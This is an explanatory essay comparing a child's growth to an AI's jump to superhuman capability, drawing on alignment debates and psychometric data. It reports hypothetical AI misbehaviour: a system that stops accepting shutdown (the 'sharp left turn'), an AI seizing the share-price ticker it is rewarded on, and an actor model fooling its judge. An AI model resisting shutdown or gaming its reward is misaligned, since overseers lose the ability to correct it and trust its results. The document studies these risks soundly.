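# Whether a child's growth into an adult resembles a jump to superhuman AI

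## What is the argument from growing up, and why does the size of the gain matter?

The developmental analogy compares an AI system becoming more capable to a child growing up. A newborn can do almost nothing for itself, but twenty years later the same person can earn a living and look after a newborn. Many people keep caring about much the same things as they grow up, such as family, friends, comfort and fair treatment. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, find this encouraging. If human values persist through such a large gain in competence, an AI system's values might too. Critics answer that a person's gain is small and slow and stops at the human level, while an AI system could go far past that level, perhaps within months.

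Both camps use *capability* to mean how well an agent can bring about results across tasks, whatever results it aims at, and *values* to mean what an agent cares about and acts for. An agent can understand what other people value without caring about it, as a good swindler does with a victim. For both camps, *alignment* is the match between what an AI system aims at and what its developers or users intend. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, describe the alignment problem as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems behave in ways people prefer. Both camps call an AI *superhuman* if it outperforms the best humans, either in one field, as chess programs have done for decades, or in nearly all fields. The argument from growing up concerns the second kind.

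To *generalise* is to keep working in situations unlike those met in learning or training. Someone who learned to drive in a dry summer finds out on the first icy morning how well the skill generalises. Researchers call this kind of change a *distribution shift*, meaning that the situations the learner faces no longer match the ones they learned from. A distribution shift can affect values too. A person who was scrupulously honest in a village where everyone would have found out about a lie may or may not stay honest in a big city. Skill and honesty needn't generalise equally well, and an AI system could likewise stay competent in a strange situation but stop aiming at what its makers intended.

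### Which generalises further?

The analogy is part of an ongoing dispute over whether an AI's capability or its alignment holds up better in unfamiliar situations. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, expects capability to hold up better. He imagines a firm that trains its systems in video games and simulated worlds. They learn to pursue goals that the operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from the game, and to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft. They also answer moral dilemmas correctly, and the firm concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes general enough to master subjects far outside its training. It remains competent there but is no longer willing to accept shutdown. Soares calls this predicted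 point, at which an AI's capabilities generalise widely but its alignment does not, the "sharp left turn".

Soares explains this by comparing competence to a valley into which many paths lead. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so a system that keeps improving tends to become generally competent. But competence doesn't determine what the system will use it for, and no similar process draws its aims towards the developers'. Worse, a capable system with nearly any goal has reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve anything while it is off. Soares cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured only genetic fitness, but once humans were clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

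Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, attributes the difference to feedback. He argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that reality "hits back" when a system holds a false belief, because its predictions fail and training corrects whatever produced them. Training does not correct a skewed goal as long as the goal produces the right behaviour on the cases that training covers. Yudkowsky also thinks that a fairly simple common structure underlies all competent thinking, which is why people whose ancestors never left the savannah could walk on the Moon, and he denies that alignment has a similarly simple core. For evidence, he too relies on human evolution, the only case so far of an outer process producing a general intelligence.

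Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued the reverse in 2024. He claimed that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so alignment should generalise further than capability. Part of his case comes from reinforcement learning (RL), training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward. Chatbot developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score the first one's answers, and it can work even as a small attachment to the main system. A judge can also be cautious and mark anything unfamiliar as bad, whereas an agent has to act despite its uncertainty. Similarly, checking a proof is easier than finding one. Millidge observes that people mostly recognise a good outcome when they see it but fail to achieve it, and that in children the ability to recognise one develops first. Steven Byrnes (2025) illustrates the optimists' point in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*,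 a long review of the dispute: Byrnes has no idea how to make a super-plague, and is firmly against making one.

Quintin Pope disputes the evolutionary precedent in an essay that won a $50,000 first prize from the foundation Open Philanthropy in September 2023, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. An animal learns a great deal during its life, but nearly all of it dies with the animal because only genes pass to the next generation. Pope estimates that a brain that adjusts itself twice a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time natural selection makes one. Once culture let people hand down even a little of what they had learned, progress sped up enormously. Pope argues that this explains the burst in human progress, and that AI training could not repeat it because nobody throws away billions of steps of learning after every small change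 to the design. He also rejects the condom example, because modern people formed their values while growing up in modern life, rather than learning them on the savannah and losing them later. On his view, a human precedent for AI training should come from *within-lifetime learning*, meaning what one brain learns between birth and death, as opposed to what evolution built in.

### Childhood as a model of training

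Byrnes is far more pessimistic than Pope about AI, but he agrees that evolution is the wrong comparison for detailed predictions. He prefers the pairing below, which uses the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man.

| Human intelligence | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the Pac-Man agent |
| Within-lifetime learning | Training the agent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |
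| Evolution | At most, an automated search over a few settings in the code |

With the pairing in place, the developmental analogy comes to three premises and a conclusion.

1. People gain greatly in capability between birth and adulthood.
2. Their values largely persist through that gain, or extend sensibly to new situations.
3. AI training resembles within-lifetime learning.
4. So an AI's values may persist, or extend sensibly, as its capability grows.

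Nora Belrose and Pope read the second and third premises hopefully in an essay that Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Parents can't see inside a child's brain, and role models, rewards and punishments are crude tools, yet most children take on the values of their culture and turn out reasonably kind. AI developers can inspect and adjust every number in a model, so they ought to do better. Belrose and Pope admit that raising humans has had mixed results, since plenty of people are selfish when they can get away with it.

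Byrnes thinks children are born with drives that make them want company and approval, and that parents are responsible for a child's kindness in roughly the way they are responsible for its four-chambered heart, through genes rather than upbringing. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would take some hundreds of lines of code, if anyone knew how to write them. This weakens the third premise more than the second, because an AI system trained without those drives would resemble a child born without them, and we can learn little from ordinary childhood about how such a child turns out. Byrnes also worries about language models, the systems behind chatbots. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to output the text it predicts will come next, whereas a child copies an adult because it wants to. Predicting and wanting are separate in a brain but may not be in a language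 model. How closely childhood resembles training therefore depends on what kind of AI people build, and Byrnes expects the most powerful kind to work more like a brain than today's language models do.

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, trace the comparison between AI and children to Alan Turing's 1950 paper, in which he asked why anyone should program an adult mind directly when they could build a "child machine" and educate it. Turing divided the job into a child programme and an education process. He treated reward and punishment as only part of the education, and foresaw that the teacher might not understand what was happening inside the pupil.

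Seventy-five years later Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, revived the idea for language models. They object that developers first make a model capable and only then add values, as a surface layer that anyone can remove. They propose raising a model "much like a child", with values present from the first word of its training text. The text would read as one individual's experience. *Moby Dick* would appear as a book that an "I" is reading today, and forestry as something a kind grandfather explains, with a word about stewardship. Simple lessons would come before hard dilemmas. In a footnote they warn against relying too heavily on comparisons with people, but add that people are the only example anyone has of aligning an organism with general intelligence. They hope that values learned together with skills will be hard to separate from those skills.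 If so, a later gain in skill might carry the values along with it, which Soares denies. The paper reports no test of this expectation, though others have since begun experiments on raising models.

### Judging early and keeping one's values

Childhood supports two different conclusions about AI, and writers on both sides tend to run them together.

One version of the argument concerns the order in which abilities develop. According to Millidge, young children know very well what they want, and can tell when things have gone wrong even in a new situation, long before they can do much about it. A two-year-old whose brother has taken the last biscuit sees at once that this is unfair, but can only scream. If AI systems learn in the same order, they will have a reasonable grasp of good and bad outcomes well before they can cause great harm.

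The other version of the argument is about whether values persist. An adult can do vastly more than they could as an infant and still loves the same people, so the values that were there before the gain in ability are still there after it. Most of the comfort people draw from growing up comes from this version, because the fear about AI is that a well-behaved system will stop behaving well once it becomes powerful.

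The order version is easier to defend but supports a weaker conclusion. Telling good outcomes from bad is a kind of knowledge, and knowing what people value is different from valuing it. Soares had this distinction in mind in 2022 when he wrote that a language model's skill at moral questions is weak evidence either way about how hard alignment is. He pointed out that chimpanzees learn from human cues more readily than squirrels do, yet nobody concludes that a cleverer chimpanzee would stop eating out of hunger and eat only for the sake of its genes. The gap between knowing and wanting is the central problem for an AI system that has learned about human wants from human writing, but it hardly arises for a two-year-old, who judges by its own wants.

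The persistence version does address what the system cares about, but it also needs the second premise to be true, and adults don't simply keep the values they started with. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes how people question whether they have the right values and sometimes try to change them. It argues that an AI that did the same would not by default change itself in the way people would want. Byrnes makes a related point about testing, comparing a system that keeps working out new things on its own to a person whose goals shift over decades. No amount of observation beforehand gives much confidence about where such a person will end up.

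Alex Turner, writing with Pope's help, uses human beings for another purpose, to study how minds come to have values. Theorists had used idealised mathematical agents to work on the problem of designing an AI that cares about real diamonds. Turner responded that some human minds already care about diamonds, and that some definite process in their brains produced the caring. Turner expects the first AI with general intelligence to form its values in a way much closer to that process than to anything in the idealised models. If aliens announced that they had built computers out of protein, and that some had ended up with human values, Turner argues, alignment researchers would drop everything to find out how. One reader objected that this was like announcing that atomic nuclei contain energy, when the difficulty lies in getting it out. The reply was that physicists had at least tried hard to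 get it out, while almost nobody had tried to learn how human values form.

Turner wants to find the mechanism that makes alignment work in people, so that designers can use it or alter it, much as engineers learned from birds without building one. He explicitly rejects the extrapolation that because alignment works tolerably in people and dogs, it will work in something a bit smarter. The size of the gain is therefore no reason to ignore his programme, but it does affect how far the findings would apply, since a mechanism that works in people might depend on conditions that a much larger gain would remove.

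### Size, speed and kind

The critics' objection to the analogy has three parts. *AGI Ruin* contains all three, although Yudkowsky directed them at alignment research in general rather than at arguments about children.

The first part of the argument concerns the size of the gain. Yudkowsky argues that neither human ability nor human learning speed sets an upper limit for AI. He adds that a move to a much higher level of intelligence is in itself a drastic distribution shift, because it opens up options that did not exist at the lower level. Growing up also opens up options, but other adults already have them, along with laws and habits for dealing with people who misuse them. One of Turner's readers made the same point about power, arguing that people learn to get along among others of roughly their own strength, and that there is little reason to expect decency from someone who had known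 since birth that they could win any conflict by destroying the other side.

Second, the speed of the gain matters. Yudkowsky expects fast gains to break many of the conditions that alignment depends on at about the same time. He gives the example of human evolution, where farming did not separate people's behavior from genetic fitness, but a later burst of technology, including contraception, did. Pope's criticism of evolutionary precedents applies to this example, but the worry about speed doesn't depend on the example, because parents have years to notice that something is going wrong with a child, while the supervisors of a fast-improving AI might have weeks.

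The third part, kind, is the claim that an AI does not think in human concepts at all, so its growth would not resemble a person's. Yudkowsky wrote this about GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and called its thoughts "utterly alien". This part looks the most open to doubt of the three. Millidge notes that language models pick up a fairly robust understanding of human values from human writing and judge situations about as well as people do, which would be odd if they shared none of our concepts. Byrnes instead expects a change of kind because an AI may come to build up new knowledge without a teacher.

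A large gain weakens the persistence version much more than the order version. We have seen what happens to people's values between infancy and adulthood, but the persistence version draws a conclusion about abilities beyond those of any human adult. The larger the jump, the more of the argument is extrapolation. The order version makes no claim about what happens to values beyond the human range. If judgement comes before power, even a system that later exceeds every human in nearly every field would first have passed through a stage at which it understood more than it could do.

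Millidge mentions one way a very large gain can still cause trouble for the order version. When one model acts and another judges, an actor trained directly against the judge may find outcomes that the judge wrongly scores as good, and the risk grows when the actor is much more powerful than the judge. A child's judgement and abilities are at least part of the same mind. Given this risk, early judgement would be worth having only if it kept improving as the abilities did.

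Another, more fundamental reply to Turner and Pope disputes the human evidence itself. The critic argued that human values are not especially stable, and that people simply call whatever stays constant within their human limits their values. If people could change their own minds at will and became far more intelligent, the critic wrote, different things would stay constant. Turner asked whether someone who had pills that would each install a different set of values, and who fully understood what each pill did, would really choose one that left them with almost nothing they now cared about. The critic conceded that this had been the wrong angle and offered a different case, in which an AI runs a company and is rewarded according to the share price shown on a ticker. While the AI is weak, it can raise the displayed price only by making the company worth more. Once it is strong enough, it takes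 control of the ticker. Its reward is the same throughout, and it looked like a good chief executive only because it was weak.

The critic saw the same pattern in contraception. Wanting sex and wanting children once looked like a single want, and when technology allowed people to separate the two, many kept the first and dropped the second. Most people today would say that their real values survived, but people asked beforehand would have given very mixed answers. Turner disagreed that this was the same as seizing the ticker, since these wants had grown out of many separate past rewards. Both agreed that people cope rather well when their picture of the world changes, but the critic doubted that the purely human way of coping would extend to superintelligence. If the critic is right, the trouble starts at the second premise, because part of the constancy that people show between childhood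 and old age would come from how little their power grows, and a much larger gain would remove that part.

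## How much more capable does a person become between infancy and adulthood?

The critic who argued with Turner suspected that people's values look constant partly because their power grows so little. Testing that idea requires measuring how much their power grows. IQ, the most familiar measure of mental ability, can't show this growth because test publishers compare each person only with others of the same age. An average person therefore scores 100 at five, ten and twenty.

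IQ was originally closer to a measure of growth. *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities* (Ruf, 2003), a guide to the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, describes how early testers gave each question to children of every age and noted the age at which half of them passed it. A child who could do what the average eight-year-old does had a mental age of eight. Testers then divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old with a mental age of eight scored 133. Dividing by age removed growth from the score, and so does the modern method, in which publishers rank a child among children of the same age and convert the rank to a scale. The scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, of 15. About two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115.

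Mental age rises as a child grows, but a year of mental age isn't a fixed amount of ability. LaForte, McGrew and Schrank (2015), in *Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Early Cognitive and Academic Development*, a technical bulletin on tests for young children, warn that an eight-month delay is a much bigger shortfall when an ability is growing fast than when it is growing slowly. Mental age also fails for adults, as Ruf points out, because different abilities peak at different ages in adulthood. To track change within one person, Farmer, Thurm and colleagues, in a 2025 journal abstract on the website of Stanford Health Care, recommend person-ability scores, which, unlike IQ, don't depend on how other people of the same age perform.

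### A scale that children and adults share

Person-ability scores on the major tests come from the Rasch model, in which the chance of solving an item depends only on the person's ability minus the item's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

P is the chance of success and e is a constant, about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero, so P is one half. The more ability exceeds difficulty, the closer P gets to 1, though it never reaches it. Chess ratings use a formula of the same form, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty.

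The unit of ability here is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. Each extra logit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. A person with a 50% chance of solving an item would have a 73% chance after gaining one logit, 88% after two and 95% after three.

The Woodcock-Johnson tests, an American battery with norms from early childhood to past ninety, report ability on the W scale, which is the logit scale in different units:

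W = 9.1024 × logits + 500

*Relative Proficiency*, a chapter of an online textbook on psychological testing, explains that the multiplier is 20 divided by the natural logarithm of 9, which produces round numbers. A person whose ability exceeds an item's difficulty by 20 W points has odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance, of answering it correctly. A 10-point advantage gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. The formula matches the table that LaForte and colleagues print for examiners, which lists a 96.4% chance for someone 30 points ahead of an item and 3.6% for someone 30 points behind.

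A 10-point gain means the same thing anywhere on the scale. *Comparative Longitudinal Structural Analyses of the Growth and Decline of Multiple Intellectual Abilities* (McArdle, Ferrer-Caja and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a kindergartner learning to blend speech sounds and a college student learning calculus. If each gains 10 points, each will succeed 75% of the time at tasks where they used to succeed 50% of the time.

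Only differences between W scores are meaningful, because the average ten-year-old's score was arbitrarily set at 500. The average adult scores about 520, which looks like 4% more than a ten-year-old. If the publishers had set the ten-year-old average at 100 instead, the same adult would seem 20% more able, though nobody's abilities would have changed. *WJ-IV W_score functions*, an anonymous spreadsheet of curves fitted to the averages in the battery's 2014 manual, wrongly describes W as a ratio scale, on which one person could be some percentage more able than another.

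### From two to twenty-five

McArdle and colleagues had at least two sets of scores for each of 1,193 people aged 2 to 95, and gathered the retests between 1988 and 1996. Half of them took the second test within about two years of the first. Nobody in the study grew from a toddler into an adult, so the researchers joined the short stretches of many lives into one curve. For the battery's broad composite, which averages seven abilities including reasoning, vocabulary, memory and speed, the curve for the average person is:

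W = 424.8 + 117.7 × (e^(−0.0065 × age) − e^(−0.1165 × age))

The second exponential shrinks quickly during childhood, and since the formula subtracts it, the score rises. The first exponential shrinks slowly throughout life and eventually lowers the score. The averages below come from this formula, and the last column applies the Rasch model to a single item of difficulty 500.

| Age | Average W | Logits gained since age two | Chance of solving the item |
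|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 447.7 | 0 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 457.2 | 1.0 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 473.0 | 2.8 | 5% |
| 8 | 490.2 | 4.7 | 25% |
| 10 | 498.4 | 5.6 | 46% |
| 12 | 504.6 | 6.2 | 62% |
| 15 | 511.1 | 7.0 | 77% |
| 18 | 515.0 | 7.4 | 84% |
| 25 | 518.5 | 7.8 | 88% |

In the first row, the two-year-old's score is 52.3 points below the item's difficulty (447.7 − 500), a difference of −5.74 logits at 9.1024 points per logit. The chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^5.74), which is 1 in 312, or about 0.3%. The average 25-year-old scores 18.5 points above the item's difficulty, or 2.03 logits, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−2.03), or 88%. Between the two ages, the average person gains 70.7 points, or 7.8 logits, which multiplies the odds of solving any given item by about 2,400.

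The percentages depend heavily on the choice of item. On an easy item of difficulty 460, the two-year-old succeeds 21% of the time and the adult 99.8%. On a hard item of difficulty 540, the two-year-old's chance is about 1 in 25,000 and the adult's is 9%. Two-year-olds therefore seem fairly capable if judged by the easy item, while even adults seem weak if judged by the hard one. The gap in logits is 7.8 for both items, so it summarizes how much a person has gained better than the percentages do.

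These chances are calculated from the model, not observed by giving toddlers adult questions, since examiners stop when the questions become too hard. To calculate the tests' reliability for young children, LaForte and colleagues counted every item above a child's stopping point as wrong and every item below the starting point as right. The scale connects toddlers to adults through a long chain of overlapping items and in-between ages, so small errors in the model's fit at many links can add up.

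By age ten, the average person has made about seven tenths of the gain between two and 25. The next eight years add 1.8 logits and the seven after that only 0.4. McArdle and colleagues also fitted straight lines to separate stretches of life, without assuming a smooth curve, and found the same slowdown. The average rises by 5.2 points a year up to age six, 4.9 from six to eleven, and 1.5 from eleven to twenty, then falls by 0.1 points a year until fifty and 0.7 a year after that. Because the abilities change fastest in the young, the publishers of the newest edition tested well over 200 people for each year of age from 3 to 19, but only 298 for the whole of the twenties (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, 2025, *WJ V Technical Abstract*).

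The smooth curve peaks at age 26. Scores then seem to stay roughly level for a couple of decades, although how level depends on the data. In the spreadsheet, the averages are 521 for people in their twenties, 520 in their thirties, 517.5 in their forties and 516.5 in their fifties. McArdle and colleagues' curve falls faster, and by 55 it is back to the level of a thirteen-year-old. Similarly, Jones and Conrad found in 1933 that 55-year-olds scored like fourteen-year-olds on an American army test. In the 2002 study, people aged 20 to 49 typically scored about a point higher for each year between tests, but repetition can account for this, because having taken the test before raised scores by 2.7 points by itself.

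The early part of the curve is much less certain than the later part. Few of the youngest children had taken all the tests that make up the composite score, so the bottom of the curve is largely extrapolated. The lowest composite score in the retested sample was 456, above the 447.7 that the formula gives for an *average* two-year-old. The straight-line version, fitted to the same people, gives a gain of about 59 points between ages two and twenty, compared with 69 for the smooth curve.

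The newer edition shows a larger gain. According to the spreadsheet, the average five-year-old scores about 452 on it rather than 473, which makes the gain from five to the twenties about 7.5 logits instead of 5. LaForte and colleagues found that scores on the separate cognitive tests in their 2015 battery rose by 50 to 110 points between the ages of two and ten, with the general composite near the middle, at perhaps 80. Scores rise about 20 more points after ten in both editions, so nearly all the difference between them is in the scores of small children. From two to the mid-twenties, the gain is roughly 100 points, or 11 logits, on the newer figures, compared with nearly 8 logits on the older ones. In odds, that is a factor of tens of thousands rather than a few thousand.

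### Speed, memory and vocabulary

A composite score can hide considerable differences in how fast the abilities it averages grow. The table below applies McArdle and colleagues' separate curves to five of these abilities.

| Ability | Age 5 | Age 10 | Age 25 | Gain from 5 to 25, in logits | Age at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 457 | 499 | 540 | 9.1 | 36 |
| Processing speed | 456 | 498 | 528 | 7.8 | 25 |
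| Reasoning with unfamiliar problems | 463 | 498 | 517 | 5.9 | 23 |
| Short-term memory | 469 | 499 | 517 | 5.3 | 24 |
| Learning and recalling associations | 485 | 500 | 504 | 2.1 | 18 |

Vocabulary grows the most and for the longest, until the mid-thirties. It declines slowly later in life, so the average is about the same at 75 as at 20. General knowledge of school subjects peaks at about 30 and mathematics at 29.

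Processing speed is how fast someone gets through very easy tasks. In one test of it in the current edition, people have three minutes to tap the matching numbers in rows of six. Even a young child can match two numbers, so people improve by getting faster. The improvement is large, second only to vocabulary in the table, and more than a third of it comes after age ten.

The other extreme is the ability to learn arbitrary pairings, such as names for pictures, and recall them later. An average five-year-old is only about 2 logits behind an average adult. McArdle and colleagues had not expected this ability to peak as early as 18, and their tests of it were among the less stable from one sitting to the next, so the exact age of the peak is somewhat uncertain. The small gain is easier to believe, since young children spend much of their time learning what things are called.

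A simpler way to measure working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, is a digit-span test, which doesn't require the Rasch model. The examiner reads out a string of digits, and the person repeats it either in the same order or backwards. *Relationships between apparent cortical thickness and working memory across the lifespan*, a brain-imaging study, includes average scores for two groups. The younger group, aged 4 to 26 with an average age of 12, supplied 1,195 test sessions. The adults, with an average age of 34, supplied 876. The average forward score was 8.3 for the younger group and 9.9 for the adults. The average backward score was 5.5 for the younger group and 7.3 for the adults.

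Each gap is between 0.8 and 0.9 of the adults' standard deviation. The Woodcock-Johnson curve for short-term memory shows a similar difference, rising 11 points between age twelve and the peak, or 0.8 of the standard deviation at the peak. The match is partly luck, because the younger group in the digit-span study included both small children and people in their twenties. The adults in that study also had a higher average IQ, 115 against 109, so some of the digit-span gap may have nothing to do with growing up.

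McArdle and colleagues tested whether reasoning and vocabulary follow the same growth curve, differing only in scale. A model with one shared curve fitted the data far worse than a model with two separate curves. The researchers concluded that treating intelligence as a single quantity oversimplifies how it grows. "A person gains 8 logits" therefore describes an average over abilities, some of which grow four times as much as others.

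### Growth against the spread among adults

The W scale also lets us compare a child's growth with the differences in ability among adults of the same age. On McArdle and colleagues' composite, the standard deviation among people at the peak age is 8.6 points. In the spreadsheet, it is 10 points for people in their twenties and 12 for people in their fifties. A logit is 9.1 points, so one standard deviation among young adults is about one logit.

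In those units, the average person gains about 8 adult standard deviations between ages two and 25 on the older figures, or about 10 on the newer ones. No two healthy adults differ by nearly that much. An adult with an IQ of 130 is ahead of about 98% of other adults, and one with an IQ of 70 is ahead of about 2%. According to the spreadsheet, they are 42 W points (4.6 logits) apart, about half the difference between an average toddler and an average adult.

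People improve much less after the age of ten. The average ten-year-old scores only about 20 points below the average 25-year-old, which is roughly 2 adult standard deviations and less than half the gap between the two adults just described. An average ten-year-old scores the same as an adult with an IQ of about 70, and a ten-year-old who is ahead of 98% of their peers scores the same as an average adult.

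The persistence version of the argument depends on values that someone can observe before the gain in capability, so the age at which they can first be observed matters a great deal. If that age is two or three, the values have persisted through a gain of 7 logits or more. If reliable evidence about a child's values begins only around ten, they have persisted through a gain of about 2 logits. Two adults of the same age often differ by that much, and nobody regards the cleverer one as a different kind of being. The critics' complaint that people gain too little to be informative is therefore much stronger against evidence from teenagers than against evidence from toddlers.

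### What the tests leave out

The argument from growing up usually begins with a helpless newborn, but McArdle and colleagues' youngest participants were two, and norms for the current edition start at four. Running their formula back to birth gives 424.8, only 2.5 logits below a two-year-old. That number is meaningless, because a newborn can't answer any of the questions and the Rasch model has no finite score for somebody who fails every item. In the first two years a child learns to sit, grasp, walk and say its first words. That gain may well be larger than any that follows, but this scale can't measure it.

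Taught skills grow far more than the composite does. In LaForte and colleagues' 2015 battery, scores on the reading, spelling and number tests rose by 120 to 220 points between ages two and ten, or 13 to 24 logits, with letter and word recognition rising most. A two-year-old can't read and has had no lessons, so this growth reflects several years of schooling as well as any change in general ability. Whether to count it depends on the purpose, but there is good reason to count it when comparing capability, since reading helps with most tasks. A broader measure that included taught skills would make childhood look like a bigger jump than 8 or even 11 logits.

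The tests measure almost no practical skill. None of the sixty in the newest edition involves cooking a meal, calming a baby, driving or persuading a landlord to fix the boiler. One of the closest to everyday life is a new mathematics test, in which people explain why a problem can't be solved, for instance because a necessary fact is missing. The publishers added it to imitate the messiness of real applications. Experience probably matters more in practical work than in matching numbers, so the plateau from the mid-twenties may be a poor guide to when people become best at their jobs.

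The examiners also tested each person alone for about three hours, in a quiet place such as a library or the person's home. That is a sensible way to measure a mind, but it leaves out most of what gives adults power over their surroundings. An adult can borrow money, hire a lawyer, sign a lease and direct other people's work. A bright twelve-year-old can do almost none of this, because of the law and other people's habits. A 50-year-old who runs a hospital may have a slightly lower W score than they had at 25, but they have much more power. If the critic's worry is about power rather than intelligence, the gain after age ten is much larger than 2 logits, and a good part of it comes after test scores have stopped rising.

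## How large is a jump to superhuman AI compared with a child's growth?

A person gains 8 to 11 logits between the ages of two and 25. A jump to superhuman AI is harder to quantify because "superhuman" sets only a minimum. The term covers both a program slightly better than the best human at nearly everything and one as far above us as we are above mice.

AI companies have meant very different things by superhuman AI. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a scale of AI progress that runs from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". The top level, as Fortune (2024) explained, is for systems that do a wide range of tasks better than all humans, including tasks no human can do. OpenAI, by contrast, has talked about a superintelligence more intelligent than all humans put together. A system slightly better than the best chemist, the best barrister and the best novelist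 would come close to DeepMind's top level but fall far short of OpenAI's superintelligence.

### Faster, more numerous or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. If it were a million times faster, it would do about a thousand years of thinking in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and its thinking is vastly better in quality, as a human's is compared with a chimpanzee's.

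Children get faster and smarter as they grow, but each remains one person, while an AI can run as many copies at once. Gains in speed and number, at least, can be measured in natural units. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Their *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) defines a "superhuman coder" by how much work it could do for an AI company. Using 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's top coder. That is equivalent to 900 top coders for every human researcher, although no single copy needs to be a better programmer than the best human.

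Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this extra labour would make coding about a hundred times faster but AI progress only about five times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, argue about the results and decide what to try next.

### Twice the gap between the median and the best

Quality has no natural unit, so the same forecasters built one out of differences between people. Their next milestone after the superhuman coder is an AI that does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, again with 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. After that comes the "superintelligent AI researcher". It exceeds the best researcher at the company by twice as much as the best exceeds the median, measured on a logarithmic scale of how valuable their work is:

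log(AI) − log(best) = 2 × (log(best) − log(median))

If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the AI's is worth 16 times the best researcher's and 64 times the median's. If the best researcher's work is worth ten times the median's, the AI's is worth 100 times the best researcher's. Kokotajlo and Lifland also describe this gap as "2 doublings more" than the gap between the best researcher and the median, but that matches the formula only when the best researcher's work is worth exactly four times the median's.

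Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, applies the same doubled gap to every cognitive task. The comparison is now with professionals in the whole field, where the best stand out more than they do within one company. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* points out that such a system would by definition be a better physicist than Einstein and a better strategist than Sun Tzu. Under the full definition, its lead over Einstein would have to be twice Einstein's lead over an ordinary working physicist.

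The forecasters' later *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) keeps the doubled gap for ASI across virtually all cognitive tasks. It also adds an earlier milestone, an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all of these tasks. People might easily call either system superhuman, though ASI could be an enormous improvement on the earlier system.

A rough conversion puts ASI about as far ahead of the best professional as an adult is ahead of a toddler. It assumes that ability within a profession varies as much as test scores do among young adults, where one standard deviation is about one logit. On a bell curve, the top person in a thousand is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the top person in a million is about 4.75 above it. Doubling those gaps puts ASI between 6 and 9.5 logits above the best human.

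The supposition is shaky because professions select for ability, so their members probably differ less than the public does, and because the value of someone's work is not the same as their odds of solving a test item. Still, the result is surprising. One of the best-known definitions of superintelligence sets a threshold roughly the size of a child's growth into an adult, while critics tend to picture a much larger gain. An AI could, however, go past that threshold.

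Kokotajlo and Lifland also measured the size of each step by how many years human researchers would need to complete it without help from AI or more computing power. Getting from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher would most likely take about 4 years, with a 15% chance that it would take no time because the coder could already do research. The superintelligent researcher would take another 19 years and ASI another 95. Their 80% range for that last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, so the 95-year estimate deserves little weight. They say the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

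### How wide is the human range?

Defining superintelligence by the gap between the median and the best human makes sense only if that gap is large enough to be a useful unit. Yudkowsky has long argued that it is tiny. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he complained that people imagine a scale with "the village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He thinks the two would be almost the same point on a scale of minds in general. Part of his reasoning is that sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so a complicated organ that depends on many genes can work only if nearly everyone carries them. Einstein and the village idiot therefore have the same brain machinery with slightly different settings, whereas a chimpanzee's is built differently.

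If this is right, an AI that improves at a steady pace will look stupid for a long time and then go from below the dullest human to above the brightest before most people have noticed. Its developers would have little time to watch how it behaves at the human level.

Differences between people look larger on test scores than on Yudkowsky's scale. The gap between adults with IQs of 70 and 130 is more than half the older estimate of the gain between ages two and 25. Yudkowsky could reply that a toddler and an adult also share one brain design, so all of childhood is a short stretch on his scale, and that no existing test covers both mice and physicists. But that reply would weaken the developmental analogy. If the whole range from toddler to Einstein is a tiny part of the scale, values that survive growing up have survived only a small change in intelligence.

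AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, tried to test the width of the human range more directly by looking at how long programs took to cross it. Programs should cross a narrow range quickly. The group found that chess programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to a superhuman level, and Go programs took more than 30. Both figures suggest a wide range, but they also depend on how fast engineers and chips improved. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and overtook the strongest existing chess program after about four hours of training on a great deal of hardware. Crossing times are therefore a poor measure of the range's width, and game ratings are a better one.

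### From chess points to logits

Chess players have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The expected score of player A against player B, with a draw counted as half a win, is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

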